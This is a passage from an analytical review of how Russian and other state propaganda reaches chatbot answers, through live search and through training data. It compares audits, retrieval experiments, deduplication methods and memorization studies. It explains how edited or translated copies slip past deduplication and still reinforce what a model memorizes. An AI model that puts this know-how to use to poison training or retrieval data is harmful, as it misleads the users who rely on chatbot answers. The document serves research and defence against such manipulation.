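Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, not only obscure ones. This assumes that training affects every topic equally, which is probably untrue. A model trained on thousands of accurate reports about NATO and a few hundred false ones is likely to predict the accurate version, whereas its training text on the 13 Armenian laboratories may contain only the false story. A shortage of reliable pages can therefore lead to false answers through either training or search, and comparing obscure claims with well-covered ones can't distinguish between the two.

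Other comparisons can.

| Comparison | If retrieval is responsible | If training is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question with search switched off | The false claim disappears | The false claim remains |
| Leave search on but remove every page that carries the claim | The false claim disappears | The false claim remains |
| Ask about a claim first published after the training data ends | The model may still repeat it | The model has no way of knowing it |

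Links in an answer are weaker evidence than any of these, because a chatbot can cite a page that contradicts its answer. NewsGuard found chatbots that debunked a story but still listed Pravda articles among their sources.

An audit also needs a way to detect models that merely agree with the user. Auditors could ask about an invented event that no website has reported. If chatbots accept it as often as they accept the Pravda stories, the wording of the question explains the result, rather than search or training.

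Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, because ordinary users seldom change that setting. This makes the answers realistic but leaves out the most informative comparison, between the same model's answers with search on and with search off. NewsGuard didn't make that comparison either. Auditors can usually control search through companies' developer interfaces, though a model may behave differently there than in the consumer product.

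### State outlets beyond Pravda

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studies extremism and disinformation. In its report *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in each of five languages. Nearly 18 per cent of the 300 answers cited Russian state media, a site tied to Russian intelligence or a covert influence operation. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones, such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24 per cent for prompts in which a supposed journalist demanded material to support a pro-Russian view.

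Only two links in the audit led to Pravda. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that volume alone gives the network unusual influence over chatbots. However, the audit's questions were much broader than NewsGuard's, and the companies may have acted against the sites after the earlier report.

The 18 per cent figure counts citations, so an answer that cites the state broadcaster RT to explain Russia's position counts the same as one that accepts RT's account. The language of the question made little difference. Russian sources were cited in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The chatbots cited roughly the same sources in all five languages, and many of those sources were in English.

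A lack of coverage can't easily explain these citations, because NATO and the peace talks are among the most heavily reported subjects in the world. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids could explain why some topics drew more state sources than others, but the audit didn't examine the search results. Reliable reporting may also exist where a chatbot can't read it, such as behind a paywall. Some leading newspapers block AI crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China remain freely available, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) from the US policy institute FDD.

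FDD found state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure covers several governments' outlets, while the 18 per cent covers Russian sources only, so the two are poorly suited to comparison.

Copying can defeat attempts to keep an outlet out of search results. When Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an RT article that a little-known Azerbaijani site had reposted. Blocking RT's own address would not have removed this copy. Copies may also make a claim look better supported than it is if a chatbot retrieves several pages that repeat one original, even if the model was never trained on them.

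The British think tank Demos studied such a case in 2026, as Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded in 2021 by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU and US sanctions. They asked models from five companies about the claims in English, French and German. In 16.6 per cent of the answers, the model endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

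Miller (2026), who led the research, puts the total at 3,000 answers in *AI Manipulation* and says they cited the group's material through 437 different links, on a set of sites that made one source look like many. Miller attributes the result to manipulation of what models retrieve rather than what they learn in training. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos never checked whether the models had remembered the material. The objection is fair for older claims, because the group has been publishing since 2021. The links suggest retrieval, but they can't show what the same models would have answered without it.

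The choice of claims and models further limits the result. Carl Miller called the claims "lurid"; one was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. Few people would ask about that unless they had already come across it. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model, GPT-4.1 mini, which only developers could use, and Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. The 16.6 per cent figure therefore measures how some models treat one group's stories when asked about them directly, not how often the public sees them.

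### Giving a model one country's news

Audits observe whatever pages a chatbot retrieves, while an experiment can choose the pages and see how the answers change. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* with WorldStateMedia, a collection of state media articles that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asking about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. The model had to choose which country the territory belongs to.

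GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions with no documents, with only Wikipedia articles, or with the state media articles closest in meaning to the question. The state media articles came either from one country or from all the claimants together, and were either in English, and so mainly for foreigners, or in the country's own language. In the one-country condition, a question in Russian retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. Li and colleagues compare this to a language in which one state's media dominate the available sources, which is close to an artificial data void.

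The measure of geopolitical bias compares how often answers in different languages match Wikipedia's:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{con}} - A_{\text{non}}}{A_{\text{non}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{con}}$ is the rate of agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory, and $A_{\text{non}}$ is the average rate in the other claimants' languages. If the rates are 80 and 50 per cent, the bias is 0.6, or 60 per cent.

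Retrieving a country's state media moved answers towards that country's claims, and English-language articles had the largest effect. With one country's English articles, the bias exceeded 100 per cent for Llama and Command-R, meaning that their answers matched Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. A user who asked in Spanish could get a more partisan answer from a country's English articles than from its Spanish ones.

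Li and colleagues suggest this may be because articles for foreigners argue the national case harder or because models follow English text more readily, but the experiment can't measure how much each contributes. The collections also differ greatly in size. Argentina, for example, has 124 English pages in the data and the United Kingdom has 6.35 million, so the closest English article from some countries may have little to do with the territory.

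Mixing the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages and less biased for every model and both kinds of article. But agreement between the English answer and Wikipedia was lowest when models read the mixed collection. Across the 16 combinations of model and state media condition, retrieval reduced that agreement in eight, left it about the same in six and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight cases. Li and colleagues describe this as a difference in factuality, but the comparison favours retrieval from Wikipedia because Wikipedia also supplied the reference answers. And where sovereignty is disputed, an answer that differs from Wikipedia's isn't necessarily false.

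This experiment is the best causal evidence for the search explanation, because the model's weights stayed the same and only the documents changed. It probably overstates the effect on ordinary users, since a real search would usually return private news sites and encyclopedias alongside state media. The four models are also old for late 2026, and the researchers leave newer ones to later work. The experiment varied whose articles a model read but not how many copies of each, so it can't show whether repetition makes retrieved propaganda more persuasive.

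### What search cannot explain

Search can't explain differences that appear when a model answers without it, such as the gap Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers. It also can't explain why their small model became more favourable to China after further training on scripted news.

The two explanations mostly concern different kinds of answer. Audits of Russian propaganda test particular stories, some only weeks old, and count false statements or links. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were towards governments and institutions, which people have been writing about for decades. A new and obscure story is more likely to reach an answer through retrieval, while a long-standing attitude is more likely to come from training, so evidence for one route is only weak evidence against the other.

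A single page can also influence a model through both training and search. Pravda pages appear in Common Crawl as well as in search results. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia articles also cite the network. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia.

Training can also affect what a model does with the pages it retrieves. In tests that Marcus published, ChatGPT-4o often put Pravda's narratives and links directly into its answers, while OpenAI's slower reasoning model o3 more often just listed the articles among its citations. The tests don't show whether both models retrieved the same pages, but they suggest that finding a propaganda article and repeating it are separate steps.

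NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes a wider rise in false answers to live search. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim about the news rose from 18 to 35 per cent, while refusals to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. By subtraction, correct debunks rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Among responses that took a position, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, so about half of the overall increase came from chatbots answering questions they had previously avoided. The rest could reflect search, new models or harder claims, since the false stories tested change with the news.

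Deliberate flooding and data voids can also combine. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until it fills the search results for its own distinctive terms. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets such gaps, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will cover some events that nobody else has reported, even without targeting them, and a chatbot that searches for those events will find Pravda's version first.

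## How much repeated political text reaches the training set

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages, largely determines how many copies of a much-reprinted report reach a training set. Developers deduplicate because repeated text wastes computing power and makes models more likely to reproduce it word for word. Their methods remove most identical copies but miss many edited ones and all translations. Some developers also put copies back.

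### How developers find copies

Exact hashing is the deduplication method that takes the least computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number, and identical texts always produce the same number, so a program can find identical pages by comparing their numbers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed 66 per cent of their filtered documents this way. But adding one comma to a copy changes its number, so exact hashing doesn't remove the edited copy.

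Another method deletes repeated passages and keeps the rest of each document. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted every position in it by the text that follows. Passages that begin alike are next to each other in the sorted list, called a suffix array, so a single pass finds every passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The researchers chose 50 tokens to be safe, after checking 25-token matches by hand and finding no accidental ones.

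Websites often repeat the attributions in news stories word for word, so a program that deletes repeated passages may remove the attribution and leave the content, as Lee and colleagues point out. A model could then learn what a ministry announced without learning that the ministry was the source.

MinHash finds near-duplicates, documents that share most of their wording without being identical. Suppose that a newspaper reprints the Marenian agency's report on Ostrel, from the invented case above, and changes four words. The original has 104 words and therefore 100 overlapping sequences of five words. Each change alters the five sequences that contain the changed word, so four scattered changes leave 80 sequences in common. The two versions together contain 120 different sequences. Their overlap, known as the Jaccard similarity, is

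$$J = \frac{80}{120} \approx 0.67$$

Calculating this overlap for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. The program applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest resulting number. Each of the 120 distinct sequences in the two versions is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and both versions have the same minimum if that number comes from one of the 80 sequences they share. The probability of a match is therefore 80/120, or about 0.67.

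Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used this method to build FineWeb, a public English training set drawn from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They repeated the procedure with 112 hash functions and divided the results into 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

$$P = 1-(1-J^8)^{14}$$

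For the two versions of the Ostrel report, this is 43 per cent, so both are more likely to stay than not. The result depends heavily on the number of edits.

| Scattered word changes in a 104-word report | Shared sequences | Overlap | Chance that FineWeb's settings match the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.82 | 96% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.67 | 43% |
| 6 | 70 | 0.54 | 9% |

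A longer article needs more edits to lower the overlap by the same amount. At 1,000 words, it would take about 40 scattered changes to bring the overlap down to 0.67. FineWeb also detects duplicates more easily when a text has many versions than when it has only two, because it links matches into clusters. If two versions each match a third, the program treats all three as duplicates and keeps one at random.

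Other developers' rules would give different results for the same pair. Lee and colleagues required an overlap above 0.8, so both versions would always stay. Their search for repeated passages would also miss the pair, since four evenly spaced changes leave no unchanged stretch of 50 tokens. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter rule for a model covering 34 European languages. In most of those languages, their software marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have occurred before, so it would remove the second version.

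None of these methods can detect semantic duplicates, meaning the same content in different words or another language. Developers also usually process each language separately, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) did in *FineWeb2*, the counterpart to FineWeb for more than 1,000 other languages. When the Pravda network publishes one story in dozens of languages, deduplication can leave a copy in each.

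Deduplication can also miss passages embedded in longer pages. *CulturaX* (2023) removed near-duplicates and repeated web addresses within each language, but Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents to state-coordinated text.

Deduplication also misses copies because the data is so large that it is processed in parts. Ettinger and colleagues had 12.7 billion documents left after exact hashing, which they divided into 32 parts and searched for near-duplicates one part at a time. If pages fall into the parts at random, a thousand edited versions of one report would be reduced to about 32, one in each part. A final step removes repeated passages, but it also works on separate parts, 56 in this case.

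### What the copies contain

Lee and colleagues found duplicates that earlier, simpler methods had failed to remove from C4, a general collection of web pages, and RealNews, a collection of news articles. In C4, 3.04 per cent of the training documents were near-duplicates, and 7.18 per cent of the tokens belonged to a passage that occurred elsewhere. In RealNews, the figures were 13.63 and 19.4 per cent.

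News had the higher duplication rates because many sites print the same agency article with small differences in formatting. The deduplication check used for RealNews compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so it could miss a copy with a photo caption above the text. Lee and colleagues found two versions of a Reuters story on motorcycles in Southeast Asia that had both stayed in the dataset for this reason.

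Much of the repetition in C4 was commercial. One 61-word passage about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times, and the largest cluster of near-duplicates held 250,933 documents. Lee and colleagues marked every page on some websites as a near-duplicate, including all 4,883 pages from one site and all 1,786 from another. Such sites tend to sell many similar products and use templated text, changing only names, places or dates from page to page.

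These counts describe training sets from around 2020, but the most-copied text on the web seems to be much the same today. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, found that clusters of 1,000 or more near-duplicates usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions. Smaller clusters typically come from one page that changes slowly over the years, such as a staff list. Neither study counted political text separately, so a high duplicate rate alone is not evidence of propaganda.

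### Copies that developers keep or put back

Penedo and colleagues first tried to remove every duplicate across FineWeb's 96 snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, which removed as much as 90 per cent of the data in the oldest ones. A model trained on the result scored little better than one trained on data with the duplicates left in.

To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. The first used the tenth of the snapshot that had survived, and the second used the text they had removed, after removing duplicates within it. The second model was better. The surviving pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in crawl after crawl, while many junk pages appear only once.

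The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can enter FineWeb dozens of times. How many of those copies a model trains on depends on how much of FineWeb its developer uses. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots. A random sample of one billion tokens contained almost no repeats, but in a sample of one trillion tokens, 5 per cent of the total, most documents occurred more than once, often up to eight times.

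WorldStateMedia, the collection of state media articles that Li and colleagues extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb2, contains 118 million articles, but only 58 million when the researchers keep one version per web address. Nearly all of the difference is in English, which has 79 million articles from 21 million addresses, or almost four copies per address. The total for other languages falls only from 39 million to 37 million, because FineWeb2 removes duplicates across all snapshots.

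These repeats come from a crawler returning to the same address. They don't measure how often different outlets print the same text. If two newspapers carry the same government script, the articles have different addresses and can both remain among the 58 million. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59 per cent were identical each time, while the others differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. Repeated crawling increases the weight of both the BBC and Russia's RT, as long as both allow the crawler.

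Some developers remove the duplicates they can find, record how many copies there were, and use that number to decide how often to repeat the remaining one. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that the number of copies can indicate an article's quality, because several users may repost an article they think well of, although websites also repeat boilerplate millions of times.

TxT360, a dataset from the same project, applies this idea with fixed weights. According to Penedo and colleagues, it repeats a document three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had 6 to 100, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000, and ten times if it had more. *K2-V2* follows TxT360 in repeating documents based on how many copies they had, but says that copying is only an indirect sign of quality.

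For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues tested whether copying indicates quality. They grouped documents by number of copies and measured how many in each group failed their quality filters. In French and most of the other languages they checked, the failure rate was above average both for documents with no copies and for the most-copied documents. They therefore repeated documents from the group with the lowest failure rate ten times and included documents from groups with above-average failure rates only once. Models trained on the reweighted text generally scored higher on benchmarks.

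If a report has 2,000 near-duplicates on the web, the number that reach the training set depends heavily on the deduplication method, even if the software recognizes all of them.

| Method | Copies of the report in the training set |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | One for each snapshot that contains the report, up to 96 |
| FineWeb2's recipe | Between one and ten, and only one if text with that many copies fails the filters more often than average |
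| TxT360 | Ten |

Counting copies as a sign of quality makes sense when each website decides for itself what to reprint. If a ministry decides for hundreds of newspapers, the copies reflect a single decision, yet TxT360 would still weight the ministry's text up to ten times as heavily as an original article that nobody reprinted. The weighting also limits the ministry's advantage, because 2,000 copies count as only ten. Penedo and colleagues chose their methods by testing abilities such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, so their experiments can't show how either kind of weighting affects political answers.

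### State media in the web crawls

Li and colleagues measured how much state media the FineWeb collections contain by searching them for 1,183 web addresses of outlets listed by State Media Monitor, a database that rates each company's funding, ownership and editorial control. They classified the outlets as controlled or independent.

Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. But state media never exceeded about 0.6 per cent of all English pages, and its share fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent over the period. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14 per cent of English pages in 2013 to 0.18 per cent in 2025, with a peak of nearly 0.4 per cent in early 2017. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Controlled outlets' share of state media therefore grew mostly because independent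 broadcasters nearly disappeared, rather than because of a large increase in government text.

Li and colleagues identify two turning points. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number from controlled outlets fell much less.

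The loss of independent outlets matters most for developers who rely on Common Crawl. Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so their training sets may have a different balance of sources.

The rise to 93 per cent depends partly on how State Media Monitor classifies American outlets. Li and colleagues applied its 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. The agency has about 9 million English pages in the collection, compared with 8.26 million for all Russian state outlets. Much of the text counted as controlled under the 2025 ratings therefore comes from the US government, whose views differ sharply from Russia's or China's. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 per cent.

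State media has a much larger share in some languages with little text online.

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets as a share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The other state media pages can't all be counted as independent, because some come from outlets with no rating. In Uyghur, for example, the remaining 41.5 per cent of state media pages are all unrated. In Norwegian, the high share of state media comes entirely from independent public broadcasters. Other sources can also dominate the text in small languages. In 70 per cent of the language and script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

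Searching by web address misses state text on other sites. State outlets supply only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX by matching wording and found a share about eight times as large, although the two studies used different collections and definitions.

Measuring state media as a share of all web pages also understates how much it contributes to particular political topics, because most pages have nothing to do with politics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a share of news pages would be more informative, but they didn't calculate one. In a case study of 269,001 articles, they compared state-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets. In English, 215,984 articles came from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones. The researchers used language models to extract factual statements from the articles, then grouped the statements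 by topic. On most of the ten English topics concerning Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the statements. The outlets also used different words for the same event, such as "rejoin" in a Russian article and "annex" in a Ukrainian one.

The gap was much smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. The comparison also leaves out private media and independent public broadcasters, which have published a great deal about Crimea. It shows a large imbalance between the two governments' English output, but not which account of Crimea is more common in a training set.

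### From the archive into a model

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for content from Russian and Chinese influence operations, then tested whether a model could reproduce some of it.

The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024. A year later, it held about 40,000 pages from the English-language site alone. The site publishes a map of its pages, which helps crawlers find them. The audit doesn't support DFRLab's confidence that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A single Common Crawl release contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 appeared in one release, they would make up one page in 50,000. They could still matter for a claim that few other sites mention.

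DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the openings of older texts to see whether it had memorized the rest. Waight and colleagues had used this method with shorter phrases. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda articles this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of them.

One test used a January 2023 article in which RT spread a false story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Meta's model completed it almost word for word. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the 17 archived copies caused the memorization. Meta removes duplicates before training, so only one of those copies may have remained, and other websites may have added more by reprinting the article. A better test of the effect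 of repetition would compare how closely the model completes many RT articles that Common Crawl archived different numbers of times.

In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News (RRN), a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta may have filtered out the site, or the model may have trained on its articles without memorizing them; a failed completion doesn't show which. The contrast with RT suggests that the total number of pages an operation gets into the archive is a poor predictor of what a model can recite.

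Web design also affected which text Common Crawl captured. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, distributes Chinese state media on websites that load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, and the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The network's press releases don't depend on JavaScript and were readable. The model reproduced one of them, a notice from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

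### Removing text by source or topic

Deduplication treats all governments alike, but it leaves at least one copy of each text and often several. A developer who wants less propaganda in the training data can also exclude particular sources. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian language technology company Tilde used lists to exclude web addresses linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the EU. They argue that Russian state-controlled media fill the web, and therefore systems built on language models, with falsehoods.

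After filtering with the address lists, the developers still found strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, as one would expect if other sites had copied or adapted state media. They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

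Such a filter requires a political judgement about which outlets count as propaganda, and even specialists revise these judgements, as State Media Monitor has done with Voice of America. Removing whole topics is cruder still. A Russian opponent of the war uses much the same vocabulary as a supporter, so the filter would remove accurate histories and independent reporting along with state propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues applied it only to Russian, so one-sided writing on the same subjects could stay in the other 33 languages.

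Leaving everything in also favours some sources, because the mix of text on the web depends on which governments publish most, which outlets charge readers and which ones block crawlers. The case for a filter would be stronger if its developers had tested how it affects political answers. The five benchmarks for TildeOpen cover grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they can't show whether the filter made the model more accurate about the war in Ukraine or only less informed about what Russians have written on it.

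## Whether repetition teaches a wording or a claim

When several copies of a report get past filtering and deduplication, a model can learn the report's wording, its claims or both. It has learned the wording of the Marenian agency's report on Ostrel if it can finish one of the report's sentences from the first few words. It has learned the claim that no civilians died if it answers "none" when asked, in different words, how many were killed. Identical copies mostly strengthen the model's memory of the wording. Varied versions teach the claim more effectively, at least in the larger models that researchers have tested.

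### What identical copies do

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the openings of passages from their training set. A passage counted as extractable if the model produced its last 50 tokens exactly. Among passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times, the extractable share rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The share also rose with prompt length. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 per cent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450, so a failed completion may only mean that the prompt was too short.

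Removing duplicate text from training data reduces how much a model copies from it. When Lee and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter model write without a prompt, more than 1 per cent of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Deduplicating the data before training cut that rate about tenfold.

Carlini and colleagues studied text that was already duplicated on the web. Text that is copied often, such as a software licence or a prayer, may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each text would appear. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions into a web corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing any pages that already contained them. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion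 or 500 billion tokens.

On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. The same 256 copies are a fifth as frequent there, and Wei and colleagues conclude that frequency relative to the size of the corpus matters more than the raw count. If only relative frequency mattered, a report would need about 950 copies in Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens to match a text with 16 copies in 100 billion. Few reports would keep that many copies after deduplication.

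However, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts after fewer copies than the small ones did, and commercial models are far larger. The RT article that Llama 3.1 405B completed almost word for word had at least 17 archived copies in Common Crawl, and Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 950 figure is therefore a poor guide to what the largest models can reproduce.

In Hubble, the inserted texts made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, and the models' general abilities did not suffer. Heavier repetition can make a model worse overall. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, devoted 10 per cent of the training tokens to repeated documents. At the most harmful number of repeats, their largest model predicted new text no better than a model trained without repeats using two thirds of the computing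 power. A single propaganda campaign is unlikely to make up that much of a whole corpus, so its effects would probably be closer to those in Hubble.

### Early copies, late copies and forgetting

Wei and colleagues also trained six small models with the inserted texts appearing only during part of training. When the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread over the whole run.

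Developers usually shuffle web pages, so a burst of propaganda published in one month is spread out across training. Text used in the last stages of training has more influence on the model, whether those are the short final stages of a model like Olmo 3 or continued pretraining on new documents. The scripted Chinese news in Waight and colleagues' training experiment had this advantage.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation of the forgetting. Using saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models, they compared the direction in which a passage changes the weights with the direction in which other training text does. For memorized passages with more than five copies, the two directions were on average opposed, so other text kept undoing what the model had learned, and further copies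 restored it. For those with five or fewer, the directions were almost unrelated, so other text did little to overwrite the passages.

The study covers only 32 passages of each kind and simulates the weight changes instead of measuring them in the original training run. It also doesn't explain why some rare passages escape interference. But it shows that a model can retain a text that appeared only a few times in its training data, so deduplication can't guarantee that the model retains nothing of a particular article.

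### Copies with a few words changed

Newspapers often edit what they reprint. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether edited copies reinforce one another. They wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted each one ten times into a public-domain book, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They measured memorization as the chance that a test based on the model's probabilities ranks a passage from the training data above a similar one the model has never seen, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

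Ten identical copies gave 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. When the researchers left one copy intact and changed four tokens in each of the other nine, the value fell only to 0.87. With 32 tokens changed in each, it was still 0.68.

The newspaper's version of the Ostrel report differed from the original by about as much. FineWeb's deduplication would probably not remove it, yet it would reinforce the original almost as well as an identical copy. So an editor who changes a few words for style can increase the number of copies in training without reducing their effect much.

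In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the later version of the work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested four models with between 1 billion and about 3 billion parameters. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an identical copy.

| Change made to each copy | Value in identical copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
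| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

A copy with 15 per cent of its tokens garbled increased the model's memorization of the original more than a fluent paraphrase with the same meaning did. Paraphrases that shared more four-token sequences with the original increased memorization more than those that shared fewer. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mainly on shared words and only slightly on shared meaning.

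That conclusion applies to memory of the original passage. Shilov and colleagues measure the probability a model assigns to the original's exact tokens, so a model could learn a claim from a paraphrase and still score poorly because it would word the claim differently. They also used small models and trained them further on the passages instead of including the passages from the start. They say that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning.

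Partial copies are common in real training data. The team took 100 passages that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a public training set whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They searched 5 per cent of the data and estimated that each passage had about 4,000 further versions that differed from it by no more than 14 edits. A count of exact copies can therefore miss most of the text that reinforces a common political phrase.

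### Recalling a text or rebuilding it from a pattern

Some of the near-copies in SlimPajama are Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share one template and differ in the name and a few details. A model trained on enough of them can use the template to write the article for another commune, and so reproduce a text that may not have been in its training data.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) separates recall of repeated text from other kinds of recall. It sorts the passages that Pythia models could reproduce into three groups. Recited passages had at least six duplicates in the training set, reconstructed passages followed a simple pattern such as a numbered list, and recollected passages were the rest. Recited passages were the majority at every model size. The recollected share grew from 4.5 per cent in the smallest model to 11.3 per cent in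 the largest, while reconstruction hardly increased, so even small models had learned the simple patterns.

Carlini and colleagues had checked for predictable text in another way, by giving their prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore came from its own training data, but a few were possible without memorising that data.

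Official language is full of templates. A foreign ministry might announce every visit in the same sentences and change only the guest's name, so a model that completes one announcement may have learned the template rather than that particular document. Waight and colleagues' check for predictable endings only partly rules this out, because it compared identical openings and could miss a template whose opening contains a different name each time. Prashanth and colleagues automatically detected repetition and counting patterns, which are much simpler than a diplomatic announcement.

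For a study of propaganda, reconstruction can matter more than recitation because it can produce claims that appear in no training document. Suppose Marenia's agency ends every battle report with the sentence that no civilian died. A model that has learned this pattern could add the sentence to an account of a battle that took place after its training data ended. Deleting the report on Ostrel from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the other reports follow the same pattern.

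### When a model can use what it has read

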